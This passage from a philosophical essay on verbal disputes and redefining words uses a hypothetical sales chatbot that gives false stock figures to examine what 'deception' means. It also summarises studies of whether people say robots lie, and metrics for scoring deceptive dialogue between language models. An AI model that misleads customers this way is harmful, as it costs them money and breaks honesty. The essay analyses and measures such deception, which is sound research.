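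The two evaluators may find that they don't disagree. Perhaps both think that deception-1 costs customers money, and that accurate stock records are less likely to stop deception-2, because a program that commits it may already have the right figure. If so, they can drop the matter. But one evaluator may think deception-1 is reason enough to take the chatbot offline, while her colleague would do so only for deception-2. That is a real disagreement, and it may be what they cared about all along. They would have to settle it by arguing about harm to customers and the cost of withdrawing the chatbot, since studying the word "deception" could not resolve it.

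### Whether anything is left to discover

An evaluator might object that she still wants to know which of the two is really deception. Chalmers answers that she may be asking which one fits English usage, or which one fits people's ordinary concept of deception. Linguists and psychologists can investigate both questions, but once she knows what deception-1 and deception-2 are like, the answers won't tell her anything more about chatbots.

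A semantic externalist could reply that "deception is deception-1" is a claim about deception, and that it's worth knowing whether it is true. Chalmers imagines a prize that pays only if the man went round the squirrel. The answer would then matter, but people could find it by studying how speakers use "go round". The exact position of a particle could also matter, if an asteroid's path towards the Earth depended on it, but studying language wouldn't reveal it. Chalmers thinks it would be "fetishistic" to value the answer about the squirrel much for its own sake once we know everything else about the case.

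This is somewhat reassuring for the evaluator who, on Derek Ball's theory, can't yet know whether her report of deception is true. Chalmers could tell her that she already knows everything she needs to know.

Some candidate meanings may still be better for science than others. *(Mere) Verbalness and Substantivity Revisited* finds no strict logical relation between whether a dispute is merely verbal and whether it lacks substance in the philosopher Theodore Sider's sense. Roughly, Sider thinks a question lacks substance when its answer depends on which of several meanings we choose and none of them matches the structure of the world better than the rest. Deception-1 might match that structure better than deception-2. The evaluators can state and test that claim using only these labels, so Chalmers has no reason to deny it.

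### Asking about roles

Chalmers advises us to decide what roles we want a thing to play and then look for whatever can play them. A theorist of belief, for example, can describe several mental states and explain what each can do, without deciding which of them is really belief.

Deception-1 helps explain which messages become common, and deception-2 helps predict how a sender responds to a correction, but a shopper can't tell from either whether to rely on the chatbot's figures. She needs the evaluators to report a third property, such as whether it gives false stock figures for any reason. If the evaluators had kept arguing about which definition was correct, they might never have looked for that property.

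Chalmers expects most philosophical words to be like this, with several related concepts that are useful for different roles. He calls this view conceptual pluralism and also applies it to "gene", which fits Brigandt's account of classical and molecular genes. He allows for exceptions, where one role matters far more than the others or one property plays all of them best. He also thinks people made real progress when they analyzed the mathematical concept of a limit. They needed it to describe continuous functions and derivatives, and they found what sort of property could play those roles.

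A pluralist also has less reason to replace old concepts. Haslanger has proposed analyzing "woman" in terms of oppression. Chalmers points out that someone could find the older biological concept unjust for social purposes and still want to keep it for some medical ones.

### Arguments from what a word means

Philosophers sometimes argue that because "deception" means Y, deception is Y. Chalmers thinks that even when the premises are true, an opponent can often accept the conclusion without changing her view of anything important.

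His example is Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson's argument that knowing how to do something is a kind of knowledge of facts. They rely on a standard linguistic analysis, on which a person knows how to swim if there is some way that she knows to be a way of swimming. Someone who thinks that intelligent action depends on abilities rather than on knowledge of facts can accept their conclusion without changing her theory of action. She would now say that knowing how, in this sense, plays little part in intelligent action.

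Chalmers concludes that the argument needs another premise that both sides accept, about the role of the thing in question. If both sides agree that intelligent action depends on knowing how, then Stanley and Williamson's conclusion implies that such action depends on knowledge of facts, which their opponent does deny.

Suppose linguists show that "deceive" requires intention or disbelief. Then, as far as we can tell, the sales chatbot doesn't deceive anyone. If the shop's manager concludes that it can stay online, he is assuming that only deception would justify withdrawing it. The evaluator who favored the functional definition can accept the linguists' finding and reject his assumption. She can say that false messages that cost customers money justify withdrawing the chatbot, whether or not they count as deception.

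Many people may find the manager's assumption obvious, and rejecting it means saying they are wrong. Chalmers accepts this because he thinks common sense can be corrected. If linguists found that ordinary talk of "before" and "after" assumes simultaneity, and physicists found that nothing plays that role, he thinks the physicists' evidence would outweigh the ordinary assumption.

He does give ordinary meaning some weight. If people condemn deception, and the word turns out to mean deception-2, that is some evidence that deception-2 deserves condemnation. But arguments about the harm deception-1 does could outweigh that evidence.

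### Old words, new words and prefixes

People still have to name the concept they choose. They can give an old word a new meaning, as Haslanger does with "woman", or use a different word. Chalmers thinks theorists can in principle say the same things either way, and that ideal reasoners wouldn't care which they chose. The choice matters in practice because people have strong associations with words.

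An old word is already familiar, often has prestige, and may have a fixed place in law and custom. A government could offer same-sex couples "civil unions", but that term lacks the power and legal roles of "marriage". Partly for such reasons, Chalmers and Clark wrote about "belief" rather than "e-belief". But reusing an old word causes confusion because several meanings circulate at once, and it is very hard to change how a whole community uses a familiar word. Chalmers guesses that about fifty people work on the theory of redesigning concepts, and thinks that even a speaker addressing many of them at a conference has only a small chance of changing how they use a term. An evaluator has a much smaller chance of changing how shoppers use "deceptive".

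Someone who coins a new word avoids much of this confusion. If Strawson accuses her of changing the subject, she can agree and say that the new subject is interesting too. But people have to learn the new word, and they may not bother.

Adding a qualifier is a compromise. Ned Block used "access consciousness" for one of the things that people had been calling "consciousness", keeping a link to the old word while marking a difference. Evaluators could write "functional deception". Specialists would probably look for a definition, but other readers might notice only the second word and assume that the program meant to cheat them. Specialists can mislead themselves too. *Danger of Suggestive Terminology* repeats a complaint that programmers who named parts of their programs "understand" or "goal" produced simple-minded AI.

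### Running out of neutral words

Yudkowsky gives similar advice in *Taboo Your Words* (2008), an essay on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and artificial intelligence. The title refers to a game in which players describe something without using its name. In the essay's main example, Albert says that a tree falling in a deserted forest makes a sound, and Barry says it doesn't. When they can't use "sound", Albert says that the tree causes acoustic vibrations and Barry says that it causes no auditory experience, so they no longer seem to disagree. Barring a word can also reveal a disagreement. Yudkowsky suspects that many futurists who agree that artificial intelligence will arrive within thirty years would describe quite different expectations if they couldn't use the term.

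He is stricter than Chalmers, because he tells people not to invent a substitute word but to describe what they could observe from outside and what is happening inside. This rules out "deception-1", which still contains the disputed word. But a label is useful when a definition is long, and it does little harm among people who remember what it stands for.

The discussion below the essay shows how the method can stall. One reader asked for an explanation of "Friendly AI" that didn't use "friendly" or its synonyms. Someone offered a definition containing "shared strong attractors", and the reader barred all three words. Another commenter pointed out that the method works only if people already agree on the meanings of enough other words.

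The evaluators could have the same trouble, since their definitions use "belief", "benefit" and "intend". Asking about roles doesn't avoid this, because people have to describe the roles in words too. Chalmers replies that these words are usually less contested than the original word, and that people can repeat the procedure for any that aren't. Engineers can look for an internal state that carries the figure "forty" instead of asking whether the chatbot disbelieves its message. They can ask what produces that state, what it affects, and what the chatbot says if they alter it. If they agree about all of this and still argue about whether the state is a belief, he would say their remaining dispute is verbal.

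Repeating the procedure doesn't always help. A follower of Kant and a consequentialist may agree on every nonmoral fact about an action but disagree about whether it is right. If they bar "right", they will use "ought", and once they have barred every moral word, they can't state their disagreement. Chalmers says they have reached "bedrock", a concept so basic that no one can explain the dispute in simpler terms, and he doesn't conclude that the dispute was verbal. He thinks "conscious" also expresses such a concept and that "car" clearly doesn't.

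"Deceptive" is unlikely to be bedrock, since people can explain most disputes about it in terms of messages, beliefs and blame. But the evaluators' disagreement about whether the shop ought to withdraw the chatbot could lead to a disagreement about what anyone ought to do. If they then had no other words for stating it, they couldn't tell from the method alone whether they still disagreed about anything real.

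Cohnitz thinks the appeal to bedrock protects too many philosophical disputes, because philosophers usually argue about fundamental things in fundamental terms. He takes an example from Chalmers in which humans see two apples on a table and count two objects. Martians count three, because they treat the two apples together as another object. The two groups could agree that there are two "h-objects" and three "m-objects". But if they have different basic concepts of existence, and neither can acquire the other's, each may go on insisting that the other is wrong about what is really on the table. This would count as a real dispute under Chalmers's method, but Cohnitz thinks the two groups are still talking past each other, although no new word can help them see it. He admits that his own definitions don't show which actual disputes are like this.

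### When people need the word

Chalmers acknowledges that people sometimes can't set a word aside. In a Monty Python sketch, a man pays five pounds for an argument and complains that he is getting only contradiction. Whether he got what he paid for depends on what counts as an argument. Similarly, if a shop buys a chatbot under a contract that says the chatbot won't deceive customers, a judge has to decide what "deceive" covers, and learning that the program commits deception-1 doesn't settle the question. Courts face the same problem when a statute leaves its words undefined. Words also affect how people respond, as when a community decides that some treatment counts as "torture".

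It is less clear whether a warning for shoppers should drop the word "deceptive". "Often gives false stock figures" is short and tells a shopper more. But a regulator who wants one warning for thousands of different products needs a more general word, and then has to decide what that word covers.

Chalmers can reply that his method still helps. The judge can establish what the chatbot did without using "deceive", then ask how the word applies. The regulator can do the same, then ask what "deceptive" ought to mean on a label. Chalmers considers questions about what a word ought to mean substantive, even though the answers may depend on people's purposes and values. He calls them "the ethics of terminology", a phrase he takes from the philosopher C. S. Peirce, and thinks the astronomers' debate about Pluto was an example. The judge has less freedom than the astronomers because the shop and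 its supplier have already signed the contract. He can't just choose the most useful meaning, and he needs evidence of what "deceive" meant when they signed.

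## Whether ordinary speakers let underlying causes decide what a word applies to

Philosophers' disagreements about definitions are partly about how people use words, so philosophers could ask some English speakers, as a judge could to find out what "deceive" meant when two companies signed a contract. When people learn what explains the clear cases of something, they may let that explanation decide the other cases too. If so, a definition based on that explanation can be true to what the word already means. But if they keep applying the word by appearance or some other everyday standard, the same definition revises the meaning, however useful it is.

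Experimenters have mostly tested this with words such as "water" and "gold". Fewer have studied when people say a machine lied or deceived someone.

### Is the liquid on Twin Earth water?

In Putnam's thought experiment, a liquid called XYZ fills the lakes of a planet called Twin Earth. Philosophers usually say that XYZ isn't water. In *Water is and is not H2O*, Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people outside philosophy whether it is.

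They recruited 600 people for their first experiment through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's online marketplace for small paid tasks, and analyzed the answers of the 391 who passed two comprehension checks. Each participant read one story. In one, astronauts drink from the lakes of a distant planet and find that the liquid tastes like water and quenches their thirst, but chemical analysis shows it isn't H2O. Other participants read about an asteroid metal that matches gold in every observable way, or about animals that look exactly like tigers but are less closely related to known tigers than lions are. A comparison group read about things that had neither the appearance nor the underlying make-up of the familiar kind.

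Participants then chose the statement they agreed with most. They could say that the liquid is water, that it isn't, or that it is water in one sense but in another sense is "not truly water at all".

| Story | Both, in different senses | It is | It isn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid just like water | 54% | 21% | 25% |
| Metal just like gold | 68% | 6% | 26% |
| Animal just like a tiger | 42% | 21% | 37% |
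| Liquid unlike water | 15% | 4% | 81% |
| Metal unlike gold | 19% | 11% | 69% |
| Animal unlike a tiger | 25% | 0% | 75% |

Only a quarter of the people who read about the water-like liquid gave the philosophers' answer. More than a third of those who read about the tigers gave it, and in that case the answer that the word has two senses was only slightly more popular.

In a second version, 182 people rated the two halves of that answer separately, from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree). For the lookalikes, the average rating was 4.73 for the claim that there is a sense in which the thing belongs to the kind, and 4.39 for the claim that there is a sense in which it doesn't. Both averages are slightly above the midpoint of 4.

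The next experiment tested whether the setting affects people's answers. Some of its 456 participants read that a university science department must provide students with water for a practical test. Others read that a town forbids residents to build home pools of water without approval, and another group read about neither rule. Each participant then rated a single statement, that the liquid from Twin Earth is water. Agreement was highest among those who read the town's rule and lowest among those who read the department's.

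Twin Earth is a strange setting for testing ordinary usage, so the last experiment used salmon genetically altered in a laboratory to grow all year. Tobia and colleagues asked 150 people online and 193 graduate students, nearly all from Harvard, Princeton, Stanford and Yale, whether the fish were salmon. Both groups were more inclined to say yes when the fish were for sale at a farmers' market than when they were for use in a science laboratory.

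Tobia and colleagues conclude that people sort things into natural kinds by two separate criteria, one based on observable properties and one on deeper causal properties. They suggest that "water" may have two related senses, just as "book" can mean a copy or the work printed in it. Nichols, Pinillos and Mallon also argue in *Ambiguous Reference* that the meaning of such words shifts with the conversation. On this view, "water is H2O" fits one existing sense of "water" but not another, so anyone who offers it as a definition has to say which sense they mean.

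### Whether two answers show two senses

People who choose the answer with two senses may think that XYZ is water only loosely speaking, much as a plastic duck is a duck. Tobia and colleagues reply with an earlier experiment about a mother who looks after her children only so that others will think she cares. Participants agreed that she is clearly a mother in one sense but ultimately not a mother at all, and they presumably didn't think she was a mother only loosely speaking. So people can use this kind of sentence to express two literal senses, although that doesn't prove they did so for water.

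Participants may instead have used a single criterion and considered the liquid a borderline case. Similarly, someone might say that a 5-foot-11 man is tall in a sense and not tall in a sense, though "tall" has only one meaning here. Tobia and colleagues suggest asking people about such a man, and accept that their first experiment would be weaker evidence if people agreed with that description.

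The stories may also have encouraged the answer. The gold, tiger and salmon stories all end with a scientific report that the difference is immaterial for any purpose except scientific classification. That comes close to telling participants that the thing meets every standard except the scientific one. Tobia and colleagues took the gold and tiger stories word for word from a researcher who didn't know their hypothesis, so the wording of those two wasn't deliberately biased toward it, though it could still have been biased by accident.

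*Are Natural Kind Terms Ambiguous?* (2023) reports a contrary result. Its 600 online participants read similar stories about newly discovered samples and answered one of three sets of questions. Their answers didn't fit the view that these words have two extensions, but were consistent with the view that underlying nature is the only criterion. Both projects used large samples and similar stories, so the wording of the questions may explain much of the difference.

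Devitt and Porter (2021), in *Testing the Reference of Biological Kind Terms*, would avoid part of this problem by studying how people use a word, not their intuitions about what it refers to. A participant who picks one of three prepared sentences may never have said anything like it.

### What chemists call water

The everyday use of "water" gives little support to the idea that composition alone decides what the word applies to. In a 1994 study by the psychologist Barbara Malt, people judged tea to be 91% H2O and salt water only 83%. Yet people call salt water "water" and don't usually call tea that. One reply is that tea is water too, and that we call it something else because the difference matters to us.

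Mazzuca, Arcovito and colleagues (2025), in *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask*, repeated Malt's tasks in Italy with chemists and laypeople. In both groups, the liquids that people rated as more typical of water tended to be the ones that others rated as more central to human life (correlations of 0.87 for laypeople and 0.80 for chemists). Estimates of a liquid's H2O content didn't predict its typicality by themselves in either group, though adding them slightly improved the prediction for chemists.

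The difference between the 48 laypeople and the 62 chemists was clearer in a sentence task. The two groups were about equally likely to accept that a given liquid was "a type of water", but the chemists were more likely to accept that the same liquid was "only partly water". The chemists seem to apply a stricter standard based on composition alongside the everyday one.

This qualifies the externalist view that laypeople defer to experts about what water is. The experts here also use the word in the lay way, so deferring to them wouldn't always lead to the chemical definition. The salmon experiment doesn't settle whether ordinary speakers should defer to biologists, because about two-thirds of its graduate students were economists, political scientists and sociologists, and Tobia and colleagues approached no zoology departments.

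Answers also vary between countries. Mazzuca and colleagues describe a ten-country study by Edouard Machery and others. Indian and Indonesian participants were less likely than Americans to judge a water-like liquid by its chemical structure. But they were more likely than Americans to judge by underlying nature when the story was about lemons that an explosion had turned into something like oranges.

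In *Variation in Natural Kind Concepts*, Cohnitz and Haukioja say it is far from clear what sort of variation would count against externalism. Suppose two people both use "lemon" for whatever has the same nature as the lemons they know, but only one of them thinks an explosion can change a fruit's nature. They will disagree about whether "lemon" applies to a fruit exposed to an explosion, even though both apply the word according to the fruit's underlying nature.

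### Whether people say that a robot lied

The underlying causes that might determine whether "lie" applies are the speaker's beliefs and intentions. In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay gave people eight stories that varied whether a statement was false, whether the speaker disbelieved it and whether the speaker meant to deceive. Disbelief had the most influence on whether people called the statement a lie, and falsity had the least. When the speaker disbelieved a true statement and meant to deceive, 70% of people still called it a lie.

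Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, tested whether people apply the word "lie" to machines in the same way as to humans. He recruited 399 people on Mechanical Turk and analyzed the answers of the 333 who passed his checks. They read about Ken, a hotel receptionist who thinks the manager is in her office and doesn't want visitors. Ken tells a guest that the manager isn't in the hotel. Half the participants were told that Ken was an experienced employee, and the rest that he was an advanced robot. In one version the manager was in her office, and in another she had gone out without Ken's knowledge, so his statement was true.

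When the statement was false, 92% said the human had lied and 92% said the robot had. When it was accidentally true, the figures were 75% for the human and 64% for the robot, a difference that could be due to chance. People also blamed the robot about as much as the human.

This is close to saying "Suppose the machine has beliefs" to the customer who refuses to call any machine deceptive. Most of Kneer's participants had no trouble supposing this. If "lie" could never apply to a machine, they should have said that the robot didn't lie, whatever it thought.

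They might have taken "thinks" loosely when it described a robot. But in a related experiment that Kneer cites, people could choose to say that an artificial agent had only "knowledge" in scare quotes, and most chose not to.

The experiment also shows that "lie" and "deceive" have different requirements. Nearly everyone said that Ken deceived the guest when the statement was false, but fewer than 20% said so when it was true. So a speaker can lie without deceiving anyone. People seem to require an actual false belief before they say that someone was deceived, and the functional definition correctly includes this requirement.

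Kneer's results don't show that false belief and benefit are enough, because Ken disbelieved his statement in every version. For the same reason, they can't show what people would say about the sales chatbot, which has no known representation of the true stock. To test that, Kneer would need a version in which the receptionist's program says "not in the hotel" because such answers have kept the manager happy, and nothing in it tracks where she is.

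In a later experiment, participants judged directly whether a robot's behavior was deceptive. *Human perceptions of social robot deception behaviors* describes three stories, set in medical care, private homes and shops. According to Neuroscience News' *Robot Deception*, 498 people each read one of them. In one story, the robot says something false about the outside world. In another, it conceals a capacity or internal state that it has, and in the third, it seems to have one that it lacks. Participants rated concealment the most deceptive and approved of it least. Brewer Gillham (2024), in *Will humans accept robots that can lie?*, adds that participants accepted a lie about the outside world when it spared someone pain.

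The participants also said whether they thought anyone else was involved in the robot's deception. This is useful because a person who calls a robot's behavior deceptive may mean only that its makers used it to deceive people, as some speakers would say of the shop and its chatbot.

*On the relationship between mind perception and social support of chatbots* describes a way to learn more about people's reasons. Participants saw a cartoon in which a chatbot gets a gift it didn't want and says it likes it. They judged whether the chatbot had lied and explained in their own words why it had said that. Two raters checked whether each explanation mentioned a thought, a feeling or a motive. But the cartoon, like Kneer's story, gave the machine a state of mind from the start.

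### How well scores for deception match human ratings

Real conversations rarely come with a statement of what the speaker thinks. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) had language models converse with each other in four tasks. In one, a seller tried to persuade a buyer to view a house. The others involved nutrition advice, a request for a charitable donation and bargaining over a set of items.

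Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 20 people through CloudResearch Connect, an online service that vets its participants, to rate 15 conversations from each task, 60 in all, from 1 (least deceptive) to 5 (most deceptive). They then calculated the correlation between these ratings and each of five automatic scores. A correlation of 1 would mean that a score rose exactly in line with the ratings, and 0 would mean no linear relation.

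| Score | What it measures | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | How much further the listener's beliefs are from the truth at the end than at the start | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret | How much the listener's beliefs change, whether towards the truth or away from it | 0.738 |
| Deception count | The share of messages that a language model judges deceptive | 0.672 |
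| Falsehood count | The share of messages that a language model judges false | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | A language model's average rating of how deceptive the messages are | 0.584 |

The top two scores differ because deceptive regret measures only how far a belief moves, while belief misalignment also depends on whether it moves toward the truth. Suppose a shop has more than ten units left, and a customer gives this a probability of 0.5. If the chatbot tells her that there are two and her probability falls to 0.1, her distance from the truth grows from 0.5 to 0.9, so belief misalignment for that message is 0.4. If the chatbot instead tells her the truth and her probability rises to 0.9, her distance shrinks to 0.1 and belief misalignment is −0.4. Deceptive regret is 0.4 in both cases.

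Abdulhai and colleagues think belief misalignment comes closest to human intuitions about deception. This isn't good evidence for defining deception by its effects on the listener, because a high correlation with those intuitions can't show that a score captures what the word means. Deceptive regret had the second-highest correlation, but nobody would accept it as a definition of deception, since it gives an honest and informative speaker the same score as a misleading one. The gap between the two correlations may also be due to chance. With 60 conversations, a standard 95% confidence interval for the top correlation runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the figure for deceptive regret.

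The comparison also doesn't separate the effect on the listener from the state of the speaker. The honest shop assistant with the faulty stock record can mislead a customer as badly as a liar does, and belief misalignment would be the same for both. To test whether people would call both deceptive, researchers would have to show them conversations with the same words and the same effect, and vary only the description of the speaker. Because belief misalignment doesn't measure whether the speaker benefits, even a perfect correlation would support only part of the functional definition.

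### First reactions and ideal reflection

Chalmers defines a word's primary intension by what people would say after ideal reflection on a complete description, not by what they say when they first hear a story. The graduate students in the salmon experiment spent an average of 3.4 minutes on the survey (excluding anyone who took more than 20), so he could say that more thought might have changed their answers. Externalists can also discount quick answers. Martí explains in *The Semantics of Natural Kind Terms* that, on Kripke and Putnam's approach, facts beyond a competent speaker's grasp can help determine what her word refers to.

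Neither side can use this reply too freely. Chalmers and Jackson rely on readers' fairly quick verdicts about Gettier's stories. If quick verdicts are good evidence there, Chalmers and Jackson need a reason to set them aside for Twin Earth. One good reason would be that people change their minds about Twin Earth after thinking longer or learning more, and experimenters could check whether they do. If people thought hard and still said that the liquid is water in one sense and not in another, the natural conclusion for Chalmers would be that "water" has two primary intensions.

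Researchers could test "deceive" by telling people that the sales chatbot said "two", the customer believed it and sales went up, and asking whether the chatbot deceived her. They could then add that engineers had found nothing in the program that represented the true stock, and ask again. If most people took back a "yes" and said they had been mistaken, that would be evidence that the intentional definition fits what "deceive" already means. But both Jackson and the externalists could accept this result, since Jackson allows a primary intension to make hidden facts relevant.

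To tell them apart, the researchers would have to give people every fact about the chatbot, and then a successful theory that groups it with swindlers and fireflies. If people then said that the chatbot had deceived the customer all along, explanation would affect how they apply the word more than Jackson and Chalmers allow, although Jackson and Chalmers could reply that the theory had led people to refine the word. If people found the theory convincing but still denied that the chatbot had deceived the customer, anyone who adopted the functional definition would be replacing the ordinary meaning, as Carnap recommended.

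People might also answer that it deceived her in one sense but not in another, as many did about water. They would then have distinguished the two senses themselves, whereas Chalmers tells the evaluators to label them and move on. The judge can't stop there, because the contract only says "deceive". But he could describe the contract when he asks people about the word, since the town's rule about pools changed what people said about water.

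## Whether people keep to a new definition of a familiar word

If the shop and its supplier had written a definition of "deceive" into their contract, the judge could have applied it without asking how people use the word. But the shop's manager would still have had to remember that definition every time he read a report about the chatbot. Even a well-chosen replacement for a word's meaning, of the kind Carnap recommended, can mislead authors and readers if they keep reasoning from what the word used to suggest rather than from the new definition.

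The philosopher Arthur Prior invented a connective, "tonk", that shows how badly a word's rules can fit together. One rule, like a rule for "or", lets anyone who accepts A conclude "A tonk B". Another, like a rule for "and", lets anyone who accepts "A tonk B" conclude B. Together, the two rules let people infer any statement from any other.

A redefined word can have a milder form of this defect. Suppose an evaluator calls the sales chatbot deceptive because its false messages increase sales, and the manager concludes that the chatbot knows how many units are in the warehouse. He relied on the word's old meaning although she was using the new definition, so nobody has evidence for his conclusion.

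The word "innate" is a useful test of how often people keep to a new definition, because psychologists and biologists have been trying for over a century to give it and the older word "instinct" a precise scientific meaning.

### What leads people to call a trait innate

Scientists have called a trait innate because it develops whatever the environment is like, because the whole species shares it, or because it evolved by natural selection. These properties often occur together, but not always. For example, nearly all adults know that water quenches thirst, but they learned it.

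Griffiths, Machery and Linquist (2008), in *The Vernacular Concept of Innateness*, investigated which properties matter to people without scientific training when they judge whether a trait is innate. In the experiments, as Samuels (2016) describes them in *The Concept of Innateness as an Object of Empirical Enquiry*, participants read about the song of a real bird, such as the alder flycatcher. The descriptions differed in whether a male's song depends on the songs he hears when young, whether all males of the species sing the same song, and whether the song has a function, such as attracting mates. Participants then rated their agreement with the statement that the song is innate, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

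Across three studies, people gave higher ratings when the song didn't depend on what the bird had heard, and also when all males sang the same song. The first property had more influence, and the two effects simply added together. Function made no significant difference in two of the studies and very little in the other.

In a follow-up, Griffiths and others replaced "innate" with "in its DNA". The three properties explained 46% of the variation in people's ratings, compared with 16% for "innate". Function mattered more than whether all males sang the same song. The researchers thought both terms express the same underlying idea, and that "in its DNA" brings it out better. Samuels suspects that "in its DNA" instead reminds people of what they have heard about evolution.

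Griffiths and colleagues think these judgments come from a belief that every species has an inner nature that makes its members develop as they do. For instance, adults expect a cow raised by pigs to moo. Someone who thinks this way may learn that all males of a species sing the same song, call the song innate, and conclude that no experience could change it. But some experiences can affect a song even if others don't. Male brown-headed cowbirds are relatively unaffected by other males' songs, yet their courtship of females influences how they sing.

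Samuels objects that the experiments tested only half of this reasoning. They show what leads people to call a trait innate, but not what people then infer about it. Scientists also use several separate properties to classify a substance as a mineral, and nobody thinks they should stop talking about minerals. Besides, the participants weren't scientists, who might use "innate" for a different concept, as they do with "heat" and "weight".

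### Whether scientific training replaces the everyday concept

Joshua Knobe and Samuels tested that possibility in *Thinking like a scientist* (2013). In published research on the mind, scientists assume that a learned trait isn't innate. Knobe and Samuels first checked whether other people do too. They told 60 Yale students about flycatchers that can navigate by the sun after about four hours in sunlight. Some students read that the birds need this time to learn how the sun's position relates to the time of day, and the others read that they need it to activate a brain region. The average rating for "innate" was 4.7 in the first group and 5.1 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance.

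Moral considerations had a larger effect. In one story, the parents of a baby with a rare genetic condition choose to feed it its mother's milk rather than an expensive formula. The milk leads to extraordinary mathematical ability in one version and serious disability in the other. People rated the ability 4.7 for innateness and the disability 3.3. They may just have thought that abilities are more likely to be innate, so Knobe and Samuels asked another 20 students about an unnamed "Trait X". Nearly all children develop it as long as their parents sometimes treat them decently in one version, or sometimes treat them badly in the other. The average ratings were 4.6 for decent treatment and 2.7 for bad treatment.

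They then showed all three stories to 6,549 people online, including 1,506 who said they were researchers, among them 435 biologists and 350 psychologists. Some participants read one version of each story. Others read both versions, with the differing words underlined, and had to explain whether the difference was relevant to innateness. The table shows the gaps between the average ratings for the two versions.

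| Gap in average rating | Laypeople who read one version | Researchers who read one version | Laypeople who read both | Researchers who read both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ability minus disability | 0.61 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.25 |
| Decent treatment minus bad treatment | 0.73 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Brain activation minus learning | 0.47 | −0.12 | 1.18 | 1.06 |

Researchers who read a single version let moral considerations affect their answers and didn't treat learning as a reason to think a trait wasn't innate. Those who compared both versions gave answers much closer to those scientists give in print, but so did the laypeople, who had no relevant training.

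Samuels argues that this pattern rules out two explanations. If training had replaced the everyday concept, researchers would have given the scientific answers even when judging a single story. If training had added a second concept, comparing the versions should have helped only the researchers. He concludes that scientists keep the everyday concept and "filter" its results, rejecting a verdict when they notice that it conflicts with a principle they accept.

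The evidence for filtering is suggestive, but the comparison may have prompted the result. Someone who sees "learn" underlined and has to explain whether it matters can guess that it probably does. The results for learning are also not clear-cut, because laypeople who read one version already distinguished the two cases by about half a point, and Samuels reports a smaller overall gap in his text than his table implies. Researchers may also be more careful in their papers, where colleagues and reviewers can correct them, than in a questionnaire.

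The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009, revised 2022) describes a later analysis of the same data, *Scientists' Concepts of Innateness* (2019). Machery and colleagues compared psychologists, linguists and biologists and found no significant difference in how they judged innateness. They think scientists keep returning to everyday ideas about innateness, whatever definition their field prefers. But the sample from each field was fairly small, so they could have missed a modest difference.

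Scientists may also share mistaken beliefs about how abilities develop, which a more precise definition of "innate" wouldn't correct. Wang and Feigenson asked 1,188 people, including psychologists and neuroscientists, where basic perceptual and mental abilities come from. The participants mostly credited learning, even for abilities that researchers have found in babies a few days old.

### Inferences people make before they notice

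Filtering works only if people notice that something needs correcting. Experiments by the philosopher Eugen Fischer and his colleague Paul Engelhardt suggest that people can make an unwarranted inference automatically when they understand a sentence. For example, a reader who learns that a woman sees a picture will assume that it is in front of her, because things people see usually are. But "see" can also mean "understand", and the same inference is unwarranted when the woman sees a problem.

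Fischer and Engelhardt asked people to rate how plausible sentences were and measured their pupils, which widen with mental effort. Under certain conditions, competent speakers made inferences from a word's usual sense even though they knew those inferences were inappropriate. Fischer and Engelhardt expected this to happen when one sense is much more prominent than the others and people rely on it to interpret the rarer ones.

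In 2020 Fischer extended this work to redefined words. Koslow (2022), in *Meaning change and changing meaning*, cites the paper as an empirical study of how well individuals reason with such words. A new sense of a familiar word is at first its rarest sense, so a manager who has read the functional definition of deception, and could repeat it, may still assume that a "deceptive" chatbot is hiding something it knows.

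But the sense that comes first to mind can change with practice. An emergency doctor who reads that a patient is in shock thinks of failing circulation, not surprise. The experiments with "see" involved senses that people already knew, so they can't show how much practice someone needs before a newly defined sense becomes as automatic as the old one. Evaluators who use the functional definition every day might get enough practice, but a customer who reads one report probably won't.

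### The case for dropping "innate"

Griffiths, Machery and several others recommend that scientists stop treating "innate" as a serious scientific term. They would let people keep using the word, just as people still say "in the blood" although no scientist studies it.

One of their reasons is that attempts to define "instinct" more precisely have failed. In 1908 the psychologist William McDougall complained that his colleagues used the word with hardly any meaning, and he offered a precise definition. In 1919 Knight Dunlap described a writer who had identified a "pugnacious instinct" and inferred that war would always be necessary. Two years later, Luther Lee Bernard complained that authors called an action instinctive because it was automatic, then treated it as inherited. The writers Dunlap and Bernard criticized were inferring further properties from the word, a step that Samuels said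 the birdsong experiments left out. But Dunlap and Bernard chose their examples to make a case, so we can't tell from them how common the mistake was.

Calling a trait innate may also discourage scientists from looking for its environmental causes, some of which are surprising. For example, how much a mother rat licks her male pups affects how well they perform sexually as adults. A researcher who had already classified male sexual behavior as innate would have had little reason to study maternal licking.

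The philosopher Elizabeth O'Neill proposes that scientists keep the word "innate" but always name the environments in which a trait develops in the same way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of what the word would then add. If a biologist reports that a bird's song doesn't depend on hearing other males, readers already have the finding, and calling the song innate can only encourage them to infer more. Chalmers would similarly advise anyone who can replace a disputed word with a description to do so.

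In *Should we eliminate the innate?* (2009), Khalidi defends a narrower use of "innate" for mental capacities. He counts a capacity as innate if it tends to develop in response to experience that contains much less information than the capacity itself. This definition lets linguists state the claim that children learn grammar despite having too little evidence to work it out unaided. Fiona Cowie adds that language research using the idea of innateness has been very productive, and that scientists can make progress with unclear concepts.

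Their defense is reasonable, but it doesn't answer the worry about readers. Khalidi could use "innate" consistently throughout an article, and his readers could still take it to mean that no amount of teaching would make a difference. Samuels is more hopeful because he thinks people can filter out such inferences when they have time and keep the relevant principle in mind. But his own results suggest that researchers often don't do so when they consider a single case.

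### The vote on "planet"

Astronomers had more control over their word. Until 2006 they had no agreed definition of "planet", and the discovery of Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, forced them to decide whether it was the tenth planet. Members of the International Astronomical Union, which sets names and definitions for the field, voted for a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto. It requires a planet in our solar system to orbit the Sun, be massive enough for gravity to make it nearly round, and have cleared other objects from the neighborhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, and the union classified it as a "dwarf planet".

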